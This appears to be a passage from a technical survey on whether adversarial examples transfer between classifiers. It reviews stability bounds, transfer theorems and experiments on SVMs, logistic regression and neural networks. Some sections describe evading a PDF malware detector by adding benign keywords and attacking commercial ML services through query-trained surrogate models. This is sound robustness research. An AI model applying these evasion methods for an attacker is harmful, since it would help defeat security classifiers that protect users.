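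2. Changing one example moves this average by at most 2κ/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, then shows that the distance is below 3.75κ/√n with probability at least 97.5%.
3. The same holds for the other machine. With probability at least 95%, both are close to f_P, and adding the two distances gives

D ≤ 7.5κ/(λ√n)

With a Gaussian kernel, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 training examples for each machine, D is at most 7.5/(0.1 × 100) = 0.75. Any input that the surrogate scores more than 0.75 on the wrong side of zero therefore also fools the target. The attacker can choose the input after training the surrogate, because the same bound on D covers all inputs. With a million examples for each machine, the required score falls to 0.075.

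But a score of 0.75 may be hard to reach. With these settings, no multiplier can exceed 1/(2λn), or 0.0005. If half the training examples belong to each class, the wrong-side score can't be more than 2.5 times the average kernel value between x* and the training examples of the other class. That average therefore has to exceed 0.3, the kernel value at a distance of 1.1/√γ. So the guarantee covers only inputs that are fairly close, relative to the kernel's width, to typical members of the other class. A narrow kernel might leave no such inputs within the attacker's budget.

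The regularisation in this example is also very strong, since λ = 0.1 with 10,000 examples corresponds to C = 0.0005. With the common default of C = 1, λ is 0.00005 and the bound on D becomes 1,500. That bound is useless, because Bousquet and Elisseeff show that no such machine has a weight vector longer than 1/√λ, or 141, so two such vectors can't be more than 283 apart. If C stays fixed as the training sets grow, the bound gets worse, because λ is proportional to 1/n.

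The derivation also leaves out the offset b, which most support vector machines have. Bousquet and Elisseeff say it is an open question whether their analysis can include it.

So far, the attacker has known the kernel and λ exactly. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, bound the largest difference in score between two machines when the data distribution, λ and the kernel all differ. With λ₁ the smaller of the two values and a hinge loss, the bound is

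(1/λ₁) · (κ²·V + κ²·|λ₁ − λ₂|/λ₁ + K/2 + κ√K)

where V is the total variation norm of the difference between the two distributions and K is the largest difference between the two kernels at any pair of inputs. If the attacker and the defender sample from slightly different distributions, one can add this amount to the score required above.

The extra cost can be large. Suppose the target is a Gaussian machine with λ = 0.1:

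- If 1% of the surrogate's distribution comes from an unrelated source, V is at most 0.02, which adds up to 0.2.
- If the attacker sets γ 1% too high, K is 0.0037. Because of the square root, this adds about 0.62.
- If the attacker uses λ = 0.11 instead of 0.1, this adds 1.

These are worst-case limits, and the actual differences may be much smaller. But the limits show that the proof requires the attacker to match the target's settings closely. When the training samples are completely separate, the formula should use the underlying distributions, because V is always 2 for the samples themselves, whatever their size.

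### Moving inputs along the difference between class averages

Tramèr and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a condition under which the same attack, a shift along the difference between the two class averages, also works on a classifier of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b. The feature map φ can come from a polynomial kernel or consist of all the layers of a neural network except the last. The attacker does not need a surrogate or knowledge of the target's kernel.

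Let m be half the difference between the average positive input and the average negative input, and let m_φ be the same quantity for feature vectors. The attack adds r = −ε·y·m/‖m‖₂ to the input. The resulting change in the feature vector has two parts:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = u·m_φ + v·m_φ⊥

where m_φ⊥ is perpendicular to m_φ and has the same length. The number u measures movement along the line between the class averages in feature space, and v measures sideways movement. Tramèr and colleagues call the map *pseudo-linear* in r if the feature vector moves a long way towards the other class and only a little sideways. If φ(x) = x, there is no sideways movement at all.

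Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and m_φ. The theorem requires Δ to be much larger than the classifier's error rate, and it also requires

average of (−y·u) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |v|

The perturbation then fools the classifier with non-zero probability.

The 1 on the right comes from the linear case, where the average distance to an accurate classifier's boundary is about half the distance between the class averages. The second term accounts for sideways movement that may push the score back towards the correct side.

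A mistake in the proof makes this second term too small. The proof bounds the cosine between w and the sideways direction by 1 − Δ, but the correct bound is √(1 − Δ²), so the factor in the condition should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. For one of the models in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, Δ = 0.51, and the correction raises the factor from 0.96 to 1.69. They report whether each model met the original condition but not the values of u and v, so it is unclear which of the nonlinear models would meet the corrected one.

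Even the corrected condition can require a longer step than necessary. In the quadratic example with training points (1, 1) and (1, −1), the attack moves the two points towards each other. Their sideways movements are equal but their labels are opposite, so the effects of these movements on the average of y·f(x) cancel. Any step longer than 1 therefore fools every separator with this kernel at one or both points. The corrected condition doesn't account for the cancellation, and it requires a step of 1.43 for a separator with Δ = 0.8.

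The conclusion is also weak. "Non-zero probability" means only that the attack fools the classifier on some inputs, possibly as few as one in a million. Even if two classifiers both meet the condition, the theorem does not imply that they fail on the same inputs.

When Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten 3s and 7s by an ℓ₂ distance of 4, they tested three nonlinear models alongside the linear one.

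| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Δ | Meets the original condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

These effects are far larger than the theorem guarantees. The linear model and the fully connected network did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

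The accuracies also show that some images fooled more than one model. The linear model misclassified 61% of the altered images and the quadratic model misclassified 49%, which adds up to 110%, so at least 10% of the images must have fooled both models. For the linear model and the fully connected network, the overlap is at least 18%. For the linear and convolutional models, the error rates add up to only 85%, so there may be no overlap.

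Tramèr and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks will transfer between any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for this task. They found that every quadratic model without a positive Δ had low accuracy, so an accurate one should be vulnerable to the attack. But this conclusion relies on the original condition and does not establish how many inputs fool both classifiers.

The convolutional network had the highest Δ of the four, so its last layer relied heavily on the difference between the class averages in feature space. The attack was less effective against it because its earlier layers did not turn the change in the image into a similar change in that direction. The network still misclassified 24% of the altered images, so the condition is not necessary for the attack to work.

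The attack also worked on other tasks. When the models classified all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.3, using the signs of the differences between class averages. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On Android apps, a similar attack reduced a neural network's accuracy from above 94% to 72%. None of these experiments included a Gaussian kernel. A narrow one would probably not be pseudo-linear, because even a moderate change to the input makes the new feature vector almost perpendicular to the old one.

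## Must two accurate models share adversarial examples?

Tramèr and colleagues look for exceptions to the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and both easy to fool, an adversarial example crafted on one will fool the other. The hypothesis seems plausible because attacks transfer so often. If it were true, a model could resist transferred attacks only by also resisting attackers with full access to it, which is much harder.

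A weaker version of the hypothesis requires only that some perturbation within the size limit fools both models, whether or not an attack on either one would find it. Without that limit, the claim is trivially true, because the attacker can replace the input with one from another class that both models label correctly, so the interesting question is how small a shared perturbation can be.

### A guarantee for data from a smooth generator

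*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) answers this question for any two classifiers that rarely disagree, whatever their function class or training. It assumes that the data come from a generator g, which turns a random vector z into an image g(z). The d entries of z are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

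Suppose the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of generated images, and the first classifier gives no label to more than a fraction 1/2 − δ of them. Then, for a random image,

Pr(one perturbation of length at most ε changes both labels) ≥ 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ε²/2L²) − 2δ

If each model errs on 1% of images, they disagree on at most 2%. The guarantee is then 20% for ε = L, 79% for ε = 2L and 95% for ε = 3L. Whether 2L is a small perturbation depends on the generator. A typical z has length √d. If d is 10,000, L is 1 and images have about the same length as z, then 2L is only 2% of an image's length.

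The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set has probability 1/2 or more under the normal distribution, then the points within a distance t of it have probability at least Φ(t), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For t = 2 that is 97.7%, however many dimensions there are. The argument has four steps:

1. For each class i, take all the vectors z whose images neither classifier labels i. The condition on class sizes ensures that this set has probability at least 1/2.
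2. Expand the set by t = ε/L. It now contains most of the vectors whose images do have the label i.
3. Each of those vectors is within t of one whose image neither classifier labels i. The two images differ by at most Lt = ε, and that difference is the perturbation.
4. Add up the classes and subtract the images on which the classifiers disagree.

The 2δ comes from the last step. If one classifier labels an image 3 and the other labels it 8, the proof subtracts that image once for each class. This makes the bound somewhat looser than necessary, because the image also appears in the expanded sets of both classes, but the proof counts it there only once. Counting it properly replaces 2δ with (1 + c)δ, where c is the exponential term including its factor √(π/2). For ε = 2L, this equals 1.17δ.

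As stated, the theorem hardly applies to two-class problems, since one class always has at least half of the labels. Fawzi and colleagues say the condition only simplifies the statement, and the same argument does work without it. Let p₊ and p₋ be the fractions of images that both classifiers label +1 and −1, and let δ be the exact fraction on which they disagree. The guarantee becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) + ε/L) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + ε/L) − 1 − δ

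With p₊ = p₋ = 45%, δ = 10% and ε = 2L, this is 84%.

However, the perturbed image is itself an output of the generator, and two accurate models both classify it as outside the original class, probably correctly. The correct labels are also a classifier, so the theorem applies to them with δ = 0. If no class has more than half of the images, a perturbation of length ε can therefore change the *correct* label of at least a fraction 1 − c of the images. This bound is never lower than the theorem's bound for two models. So whenever the theorem guarantees shared perturbations for most images, most images are also within ε of an image that really belongs to another class.

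Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision is hard to fool with small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input.

### Do real images fit the assumptions?

Smoothness is the doubtful assumption, because classes of real images tend to form separate clusters. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that a generator with normally distributed inputs needs a large L to produce such clusters. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart,

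L ≥ σ·exp(D²/8σ²)

With σ = 1 and D = 4, L is at least 7.4, so 2L is at least 14.8, nearly four times the distance between the two centres.

If there is a gap between the classes, no finite L is enough. Fawzi and colleagues allow for this with a more general condition that lets the generator jump. But some jumps must then be at least as wide as the gap, and the theorem does not cover budgets smaller than the largest jump.

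In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated L at 27.01 for a generator of handwritten digits, using a sampling method that tends to underestimate it. They report that, with this value, Fawzi and colleagues' limit on a single model's robustness is vacuous for ℓ₂ perturbations below 3. The guarantee for two models stays negative until ε reaches about 18, even if the models never disagree. Tramèr and colleagues' ℓ₂ attacks on digits used budgets of 4 or 5.

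Fawzi and colleagues' experiments show a similar mismatch. On CIFAR-10, their single-model theorem guarantees that a perturbation with 10% of a typical image's norm can change the label of at least a quarter of the images. Attacks did this with about 0.02% of that norm on two ordinary networks and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore does not explain why models would share perturbations as small as those attackers use.

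Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of separate clusters by using a different generator for each class. The estimated L falls to between 8 and 10 for the digits 0 to 4. Every perturbed image from such a generator stays in its class, so any other label is a mistake.

The argument expands the set of images that a model gets wrong, and it extends easily to two models. If the images that both models misclassify make up a fraction q of a class, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/L) of the class lies within ε of one of those images. Shared mistakes therefore guarantee shared adversarial examples, but not many. With q = 1%, L = 8 and ε = 3, the guarantee is 2.6% of the class.

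The data also seem to allow much more robust models than anyone has trained. For generated digits and ε = 3, Zhang and colleagues' upper limit on accuracy under attack is 97.2%, while the best model they trained reached 58.9%. Most of the models' fragility may therefore come from the models themselves rather than the data, and these theorems don't imply that two models must be fragile in the same places.

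### The manifold attack model

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, assume that natural inputs lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, and that the two classes are at least 2λ apart. The perturbation budget ε is less than λ, so a perturbation can never turn an input into a member of the other class.

In their *manifold attack model*, each classifier's score is a product, s(x)·m(x). The first factor depends on two sets, A and B, which the model has learned to treat as the classes +1 and −1:

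s(x) = [d(x, B) − d(x, A)] / [d(x, B) + d(x, A)]

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest point of a set, so s is positive when x is closer to A. The learned sets may be wrong, but they too must be at least 2λ apart. The second factor, the multiplier, depends on a region G that the model treats as natural data:

m(x) = [a − d(x, G)] / [a + d(x, G)]

The multiplier is 1 inside G, 0 at distance a from G and negative beyond that. An input's label therefore flips when the input moves more than a away from G.

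Chen and Liu's first result covers inaccurate surrogates. Suppose the target is accurate and both models have the same multiplier, with G equal to the manifold. If a natural input belongs to one of the surrogate's learned sets, even the wrong one, then every perturbation within the budget that changes the surrogate's label also changes the target's. This is because s can't change sign within a distance λ of a learned set, so any label change must come from the multiplier, which the two models share.

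Chen and Liu offer this to explain why attacks crafted on inaccurate surrogates can still transfer. But the result holds even for a surrogate that swaps the two classes and misclassifies every input. It depends entirely on the shared multiplier, and assuming that multiplier is close to assuming transfer.

In the second result, each model has its own G, formed by thickening its learned sets in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. Attacks then fail to transfer at inputs surrounded by natural data of the same class. The proof shows that the target gives the correct label throughout the neighbourhood of such an input, so even an attacker with full access would fail there, and the result isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis.

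The third result concerns curvature. Let Δ be a distance such that lines perpendicular to the manifold don't meet within Δ of it. A sharply curved manifold has a small Δ. If a is less than both Δ and ε (the theorem mentions only Δ, but the proof needs both), then the target has an adversarial example at every natural input. The attacker creates it by moving the input perpendicular to the manifold by slightly more than a.

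On a more tightly curved manifold, this step may fail. If the manifold is a spiral whose turns are 1 apart, for example, every point between two turns is within about 0.5 of the spiral, so if a is 0.6, the attacker has to move outside the whole spiral to flip the label. Chen and Liu suggest that such safe regions explain why transferred attacks are less successful than other black-box attacks. However, an input in a safe region is safe from every attack, so this doesn't explain why transferred attacks do worse than others.

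There is little evidence that real models behave like this. Chen and Liu trained a small network on two clusters lying on a plane in three dimensions and found that its score fell as inputs moved away from the plane. A falling score is not enough to support the theory, which requires the score to cross zero.

They also show that ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks can approximate these classifiers, but their construction needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of input features. The transfer result is also weaker for these networks. It guarantees that a successful attack on the surrogate lowers the target's confidence, but not that it changes the target's label.

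### Classifiers with one convex region

Charles and colleagues prove that some nonlinear classifiers share an adversarial direction because of the shape of their decision regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and closed if it includes its boundary. Suppose p is a training point with label −1 and q is one with label +1. The vector v = q − p is then an adversarial direction for every classifier that labels both points correctly and whose region for the label −1 is closed and convex. This holds at every input the classifier correctly labels −1.

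The proof uses the region's *recession cone*, the set of directions in which one can travel forever without leaving the region. Let C be one classifier's region for −1, and suppose that, starting from some x in C, moving along v never leaves C. Then x + cv is in C for every positive c. Since p is also in C, convexity puts this weighted average of the two points in C whenever c is at least 1:

(1 − 1/c)·p + (1/c)·(x + cv) = p + v + (x − p)/c

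As c grows, this point approaches p + v = q. A closed region contains the limits of its points, so q must be in C. But the classifier labels q as +1, a contradiction. Moving any x in C far enough along v therefore changes its label.

In their printed proof, Charles and colleagues describe C as an intersection of half-spaces and claim that moving along v leaves every one of them. This claim is too strong. If C is the strip where x₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5, p = (0, −1) and q = (1, 1), then v = (1, 2), and moving along v from a point in C crosses the strip's right edge but never its left edge. The theorem needs only one half-space that v eventually leaves, and one always exists because q lies outside at least one of them.

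The theorem covers linear classifiers, whose two regions are both convex. It also covers some two-layer ReLU networks, which compute a weighted sum of terms max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). If no output weight is negative, the sum is a convex function of x, so the inputs where it is at or below a threshold form a closed convex region. As with the max-margin direction, the theorem doesn't limit how far the input has to move. It also doesn't apply to inputs with the label +1, whose region may not be convex.

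A linear classifier's adversarial direction need not work against such a network. Take the three-point training set from before, with (−1, 1) and (1, 1) labelled +1 and (0, −1) labelled −1. The max-margin direction is (0, 1). Now consider the network

f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, −x₁ − 0.5)

and give x the label −1 if f(x) is 0 and +1 otherwise. The label is −1 exactly when x₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network labels all three points correctly. (The network that Charles and colleagues print for this purpose misclassifies both +1 points.) Moving (0, −1) along (0, 1) never changes x₁, so no step of any length fools the network.

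Moving the same point, (0, −1), toward (1, 1) along the direction (1, 2) fools both models. Their labels flip just past (0.5, 0), after an ℓ₂ distance of 1.12. The direction (−1, 2), toward the other +1 point, works equally well. But the average of these two directions is (0, 2), the max-margin direction, which fails. Averaging is harmless against linear separators, but here the average of the two +1 points is (0, 1), which the network labels −1.

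### Two fragile models whose attacks don't transfer

The network in the last example resists attacks in one particular direction. Tramèr and colleagues built a data set on which two models are each vulnerable to attacks made against them, but not to attacks made against the other. They started with handwritten 3s and 7s. A linear model and a quadratic model both classified these with over 98% accuracy, and one-step gradient attacks with an ℓ₂ budget of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

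They then changed two pixels near the centre of each image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. In this XOR pattern, the product of the two pixels predicts the label perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model can't, because neither pixel is informative by itself.

The usual gradient attack still easily fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of a central pixel easily fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping the signs of both pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged.) Neither attack transferred, so the hypothesis is false in general.

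Both models received the same pixels, and the quadratic function class contains every linear score. A quadratic model that ignored the two special pixels would presumably still have been accurate and would have shared the linear model's weaknesses. The attacks failed to transfer because training led the quadratic model to rely on a different feature.

The example also shows why the convex-region theorem needs its assumption. When a classifier uses the sign of the product pq, neither label's region is convex. Raising q by 1 turns the pixel pair (0.5, −0.5) into (0.5, 0.5), which changes the label from 3 to 7. The same change turns (−0.5, 0.5) into (−0.5, 1.5), which keeps the label 3.

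Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set has this property. Their result shows that transfer is not inevitable, but it relies on an artificial pattern in two pixels, so we can't infer from it how often transfer fails in practice.

### When does a common adversarial point exist?

Neither attack transferred, but Tramèr and colleagues could fool both models by combining the two perturbations. Shared adversarial points therefore existed, but an attacker with only one of the models wouldn't have found them. This is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, because their proof that a shared perturbation exists uses the decision regions of both models.

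A simplified version with three features shows how large a change is needed to fool both models. Let u summarise the shape of the digit, and let p and q be the two special pixels. The linear model's score is u and the quadratic model's is pq. Take the input u = 1, p = q = 0.5, with the correct label +1. Fooling the linear model requires lowering u by more than 1, and fooling the quadratic model requires lowering one of the pixels by more than 0.5. A larger change aimed at only one model doesn't help fool the other, since lowering u by 100 leaves pq unchanged.

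To fool both models, the attacker has to make both changes, which have a combined ℓ₂ length of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. With a budget between 1 and 1.12, each model is fragile at this input, but no perturbation fools both. The weaker version of the hypothesis is therefore also false, though by a small margin. If two models use separate features and each is fragile within an ℓ₂ budget of ε, a budget of √2·ε is always enough to fool both. Under the ℓ₁ norm, 2ε is always enough.

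Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing one feature doesn't reduce how much an attacker can change the others, so the weaker version always holds for models that use separate features. An attacker who doesn't know which features the target uses could train one surrogate on each candidate set of features and craft an input that fools them all.

Real networks can also be accurate and fragile without attacks transferring easily between them. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped how sensitive each model was to adversarial changes and tested plain multi-step gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 common in transfer studies. Between classifiers without adversarial training, the maps had almost no similarity and the attacks transferred weakly. Adversarially trained classifiers had more similar maps, and attacks transferred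 better between them, sometimes across different architectures. A perturbation that fools two classifiers without adversarial training may still exist within the 4/255 budget, but a simple attack on one of them rarely finds it.

Transfer also depends on whether the attacker changes the input or the network's internal values. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of the input pixels transferred between image classifiers with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of a network's internal representation fooled that network but transferred little or not at all to others. These internal attacks don't produce adversarial examples in the usual sense, since no image has changed. But the results show that two networks can share a weakness to input changes without sharing the internal values an attacker could use to exploit it.

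## How well have transferred attacks on support vector machines worked in experiments?

Attacks crafted on one model often fooled support vector machines (SVMs) in experiments published between 2013 and 2019, but the reported rates vary widely. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found that a linear SVM misclassified 91% of the images they had crafted on a logistic regression model. Attacks from one linear SVM to another succeeded only around 40% of the time. Differences in the attacks, perturbation sizes and training data probably account for much of this gap.

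### Evading a PDF malware detector

Biggio and colleagues described the basic experiment in 2013. The attacker knows the target's features and classifier type, and trains a surrogate of the same type on separate data.

In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues tested transferred attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Five times, they randomly split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files into equal training and test sets. The features were counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to each malicious file and trained the surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had. To measure success, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then counted the malicious files it missed.

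An attacker with full access to a linear machine evaded it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. The success rate was slightly lower when the attacker had only the surrogate. The surrogate was trained on the target's labels, but the true labels worked about as well because the targets classified nearly all the files correctly. Gaussian machines were harder to evade than linear ones, but using the surrogate again reduced the success rate only a little.

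The type of perturbation may explain why 100 files were enough. Under an ℓ₁ budget, an attack on a linear machine keeps adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reaches the limit of 100, then moves on to the next. The first keyword was usually "/Linearized", which appears mainly in legitimate files. The attack can therefore transfer even if the rest of the surrogate's weights are quite wrong, as long as its top keyword is also strongly weighted towards legitimate files in the target. If the target's weight on that keyword is 80% as large as its most useful weight, the attacker has to add only 25% more keywords than with full access.

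The chapter also includes an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, but the attacker there had full access, so it doesn't test transfer.

### Attacks between different learning methods

Most of the later experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues used it to compare five learning methods: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the label of the most similar training image).

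Papernot and colleagues first tested transfer between models of the same type. They split 50,000 training images into five separate sets, trained one model of each type on each set, and crafted 10,000 adversarial images on every model. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the images crafted on one another, and neural networks misclassified at least 49%. Support vector machines misclassified fewer, at a rate Han and Rubinstein later put at around 40%. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the wide margins of support vector machines might protect them.

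To test attacks between different methods, the team trained one model of each type on all 50,000 images. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images crafted on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The decision tree was the easiest model to fool, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the surrogate. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of the five models was still wrong on 44.14% of the images crafted on logistic regression.

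These rates include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. Han and Rubinstein's linear machines, also trained on 10,000 images each, were 89% to 92% accurate, so about 10 percentage points of the 40% could be ordinary errors.

### Why do the rates between support vector machines differ?

The surrogate and the target were trained on the same images in the test that produced the 91% figure, but had no training images in common in the one that produced 40%.

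The perturbations also differed in size. For attacks from one support vector machine to another, Papernot and colleagues moved each image by an ℓ₂ distance of 1.5, which they had tuned to fool the surrogate almost every time. For attacks between logistic regression models, they changed each pixel by up to 0.3, which over 784 pixels can amount to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. A smaller perturbation is less likely to transfer when the two models are misaligned, so the 40% figure is weak evidence that wide margins protect a machine from transferred attacks. When the researchers later matched the average perturbation size to compare methods, they raised the distance for the support vector machine from 1.5 to 5.

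Han and Rubinstein repeated the test between support vector machines in 2017, also with five separate sets of 10,000 images, but used a different attack. It followed the ratio between the two highest class scores and took 15 steps in all, continuing after it crossed the surrogate's boundary. Between linear machines, the success rate rose to 54–71%. Between Gaussian machines with γ = 0.5, it was 65.0–72.4%. Attacks crafted on the Gaussian machines also fooled a small neural network built from Gaussian units 61.3–69.1% of the time.

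| Study | Surrogate and target | Training images | Attack | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Two linear machines | Separate sets of 10,000 | One ℓ₂ step of 1.5 | Around 40% |
| Papernot and colleagues | Logistic regression and linear machine | Same 50,000 | One step of up to 0.25 per pixel | 91.43% |
| Han and Rubinstein | Two linear machines | Separate sets of 10,000 | 15 steps, continuing past the boundary | 54–71% |
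| Han and Rubinstein | Two Gaussian machines | Separate sets of 10,000 | 15 steps, continuing past the boundary | 65.0–72.4% |

Han and Rubinstein's rates are somewhat generous to the attacker. They counted an attack as a success if the target misclassified the image within the 15 steps, but an attacker with one attempt would have to choose which version to send. The steps also grew longer as the attack went on, so a pixel that changed the most at every step could end up more than 200 grey levels from its original value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

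### The problem with one-versus-rest machines

The direction of the attack matters as well as its length. A one-versus-rest machine has a separate weight vector for each digit. Papernot and colleagues' attack moves the image in the direction opposite to the correct digit's weight vector, regardless of which other digit might then score higher.

Suppose the correct digit has the weight vector (1, 2) and its closest rival has (0, 2). Moving the image against (1, 2) lowers both scores, and the gap between them closes by only 0.45 per unit of distance, because most of the movement is along the second feature, which affects both scores equally. Moving against the difference between the weight vectors, (1, 0), closes the gap by 1 per unit. An attack that uses only the correct digit's weight vector therefore needs a step 2.2 times as long to close the same gap.

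Logistic regression doesn't have this problem, because it learns the weight vectors for all the digits together and the gradient of its loss points away from the correct digit and towards the most likely rivals. Han and Rubinstein's attack also takes the closest rival into account, which may be another reason for its higher success rate.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found further signs of this problem when they measured the inter-boundary distance, the distance between different models' decision boundaries along a line from a test image.

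For two linear classifiers with two classes, we can calculate this distance. Suppose the surrogate's boundary is d away from the image, the target's is d′ away, and the cosine between their weight vectors is R, with R above zero. Along the surrogate's weight vector, the surrogate's label changes at d and the target's changes at d′/R, so the inter-boundary distance is

|d′/R − d|

Two boundaries that are equally close to an image can still be far apart along the line of attack. If both are 2 away from the image, the inter-boundary distance is 0.22 when R is 0.9 and 2 when R is 0.5.

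The team compared the boundaries of a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network along lines from an image towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models, the distance between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the starting image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. The pattern was similar on Android apps and under the ℓ₁ norm.

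The support vector machine was the exception as a surrogate, with much larger inter-boundary distances along its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues used Papernot and colleagues' attack for this model and suggest that one-versus-rest training is the likely cause. If so, the larger distances reflect a poor choice of direction, and the boundaries themselves may be no further apart than those of the other models.

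### Surrogates trained by querying the target

So far, the attacker has had plenty of labelled data. Papernot and colleagues also considered an attacker who starts with only 100 images but can ask the target to label new ones. The attacker builds the surrogate as follows:

1. Ask the target to label the 100 images, and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Create a new image from each existing one by taking a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the label that the target gave it.
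3. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the training set and train the surrogate again.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The training set doubles each round, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. Papernot and colleagues limited the later rounds to 400 randomly chosen new images each, which cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. They also reversed the direction of the steps every three rounds, which made the surrogates more accurate.

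The researchers compared each surrogate's labels with its target's on test images to measure how well it imitated the target. Without the limit on queries, a neural network surrogate agreed with a support vector machine target 83.79% of the time, and a logistic regression surrogate agreed 82.19% of the time. With the limit, agreement fell to 77.22% for the neural network and 79.20% for logistic regression.

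A support vector machine worked as a surrogate only when the target was also a support vector machine. It matched 79.80% of that target's labels, but only 11.98% of a neural network's and 11.97% of a logistic regression model's. Random guessing among the ten digits would match about 10%.

The function class doesn't explain why support vector machines imitated other models poorly, because linear support vector machines and logistic regression share the same one. Ordinary training would also produce far better agreement. If a logistic regression model is 92% accurate and a support vector machine is 89% accurate, they must agree on at least the 81% of images that both get right. The problem must therefore lie in how the surrogate was trained or how the attacker chose the queries. For support vector machines, Papernot and colleagues used a different rule for creating new images, based on the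 weight vector of the labelled digit, and they recommend that future work try other rules.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked commercial services using logistic regression and neural networks as surrogates, not support vector machines. They uploaded MNIST to Amazon's machine-learning service, which trained a classifier with 92.17% accuracy, and then attacked it as outsiders. The classifier misclassified 96.19% of the images made with a logistic regression surrogate after 800 queries, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. With a neural network surrogate, the misclassification rate was 87.44% after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400. A classifier trained by Google's service misclassified 88.94% of the images made with a logistic regression surrogate after 800 queries.

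The researchers later learned from Amazon's documentation that its classifier was a logistic regression model, so the 96.19% is evidence of transfer between two models of the same type. For support vector machine targets, they reported only the agreement between labels, which doesn't show how often a complete attack with queries would succeed.

### Does regularising the surrogate help?

An attacker who trains a support vector machine as a surrogate has to choose C. Demontis and colleagues tested this choice in experiments presented in 2019. They trained linear machines with C = 100 and C = 0.01, and Gaussian machines with C = 100 and C = 1, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They also trained logistic regression, ridge regression and neural network models with strong and weak regularisation. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, only as targets.

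The researchers trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900 with their true labels, without querying the target. They perturbed 1,000 test images by ℓ₂ distances of up to 5, and repeated the experiment ten times with different images.

Attacks produced with strongly regularised surrogates, such as support vector machines with a low C, transferred better on average than those produced with weakly regularised ones, most clearly at an ℓ₂ distance of 2. A test that compared the two surrogates in each repetition gave a reported p-value below 0.01 for both linear and Gaussian machines. With only ten repetitions, a p-value that low means that the same surrogate produced the better-transferring attacks in all ten.

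Attacks from strongly regularised surrogates caused similar error rates even when Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogates on 20% of their data, or 1,180 images.

The researchers attribute this to stability, since a strongly regularised surrogate varies less between training sets. The formula for a linear support vector machine shows why. If C is so low that every multiplier αᵢ reaches its upper limit, C, and the two classes have equal numbers of points, then

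w* = C Σ yᵢxᵢ = (Cn/2) × (average positive input − average negative input)

When C is low, the direction of attack is the difference between the class averages, which is nearly the same in any two large samples. With a fifth of the data, the random error in those averages is only about 2.2 times as large. When C is high, the direction can depend on far fewer support vectors, and these may be quite different in a new training set.

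This can make a low C the better choice for the surrogate even when the target has a high C. Suppose all the weight vectors share a common direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. If each high-C machine has a cosine of 0.6 with the common direction, two of them have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, with each other. A low-C machine with a cosine of 0.95 with the common direction has a cosine of 0.57 with each high-C machine. An attack from the low-C surrogate must then move the image 1.8 times its distance to the target's boundary, compared with 2.8 times from a high-C surrogate.

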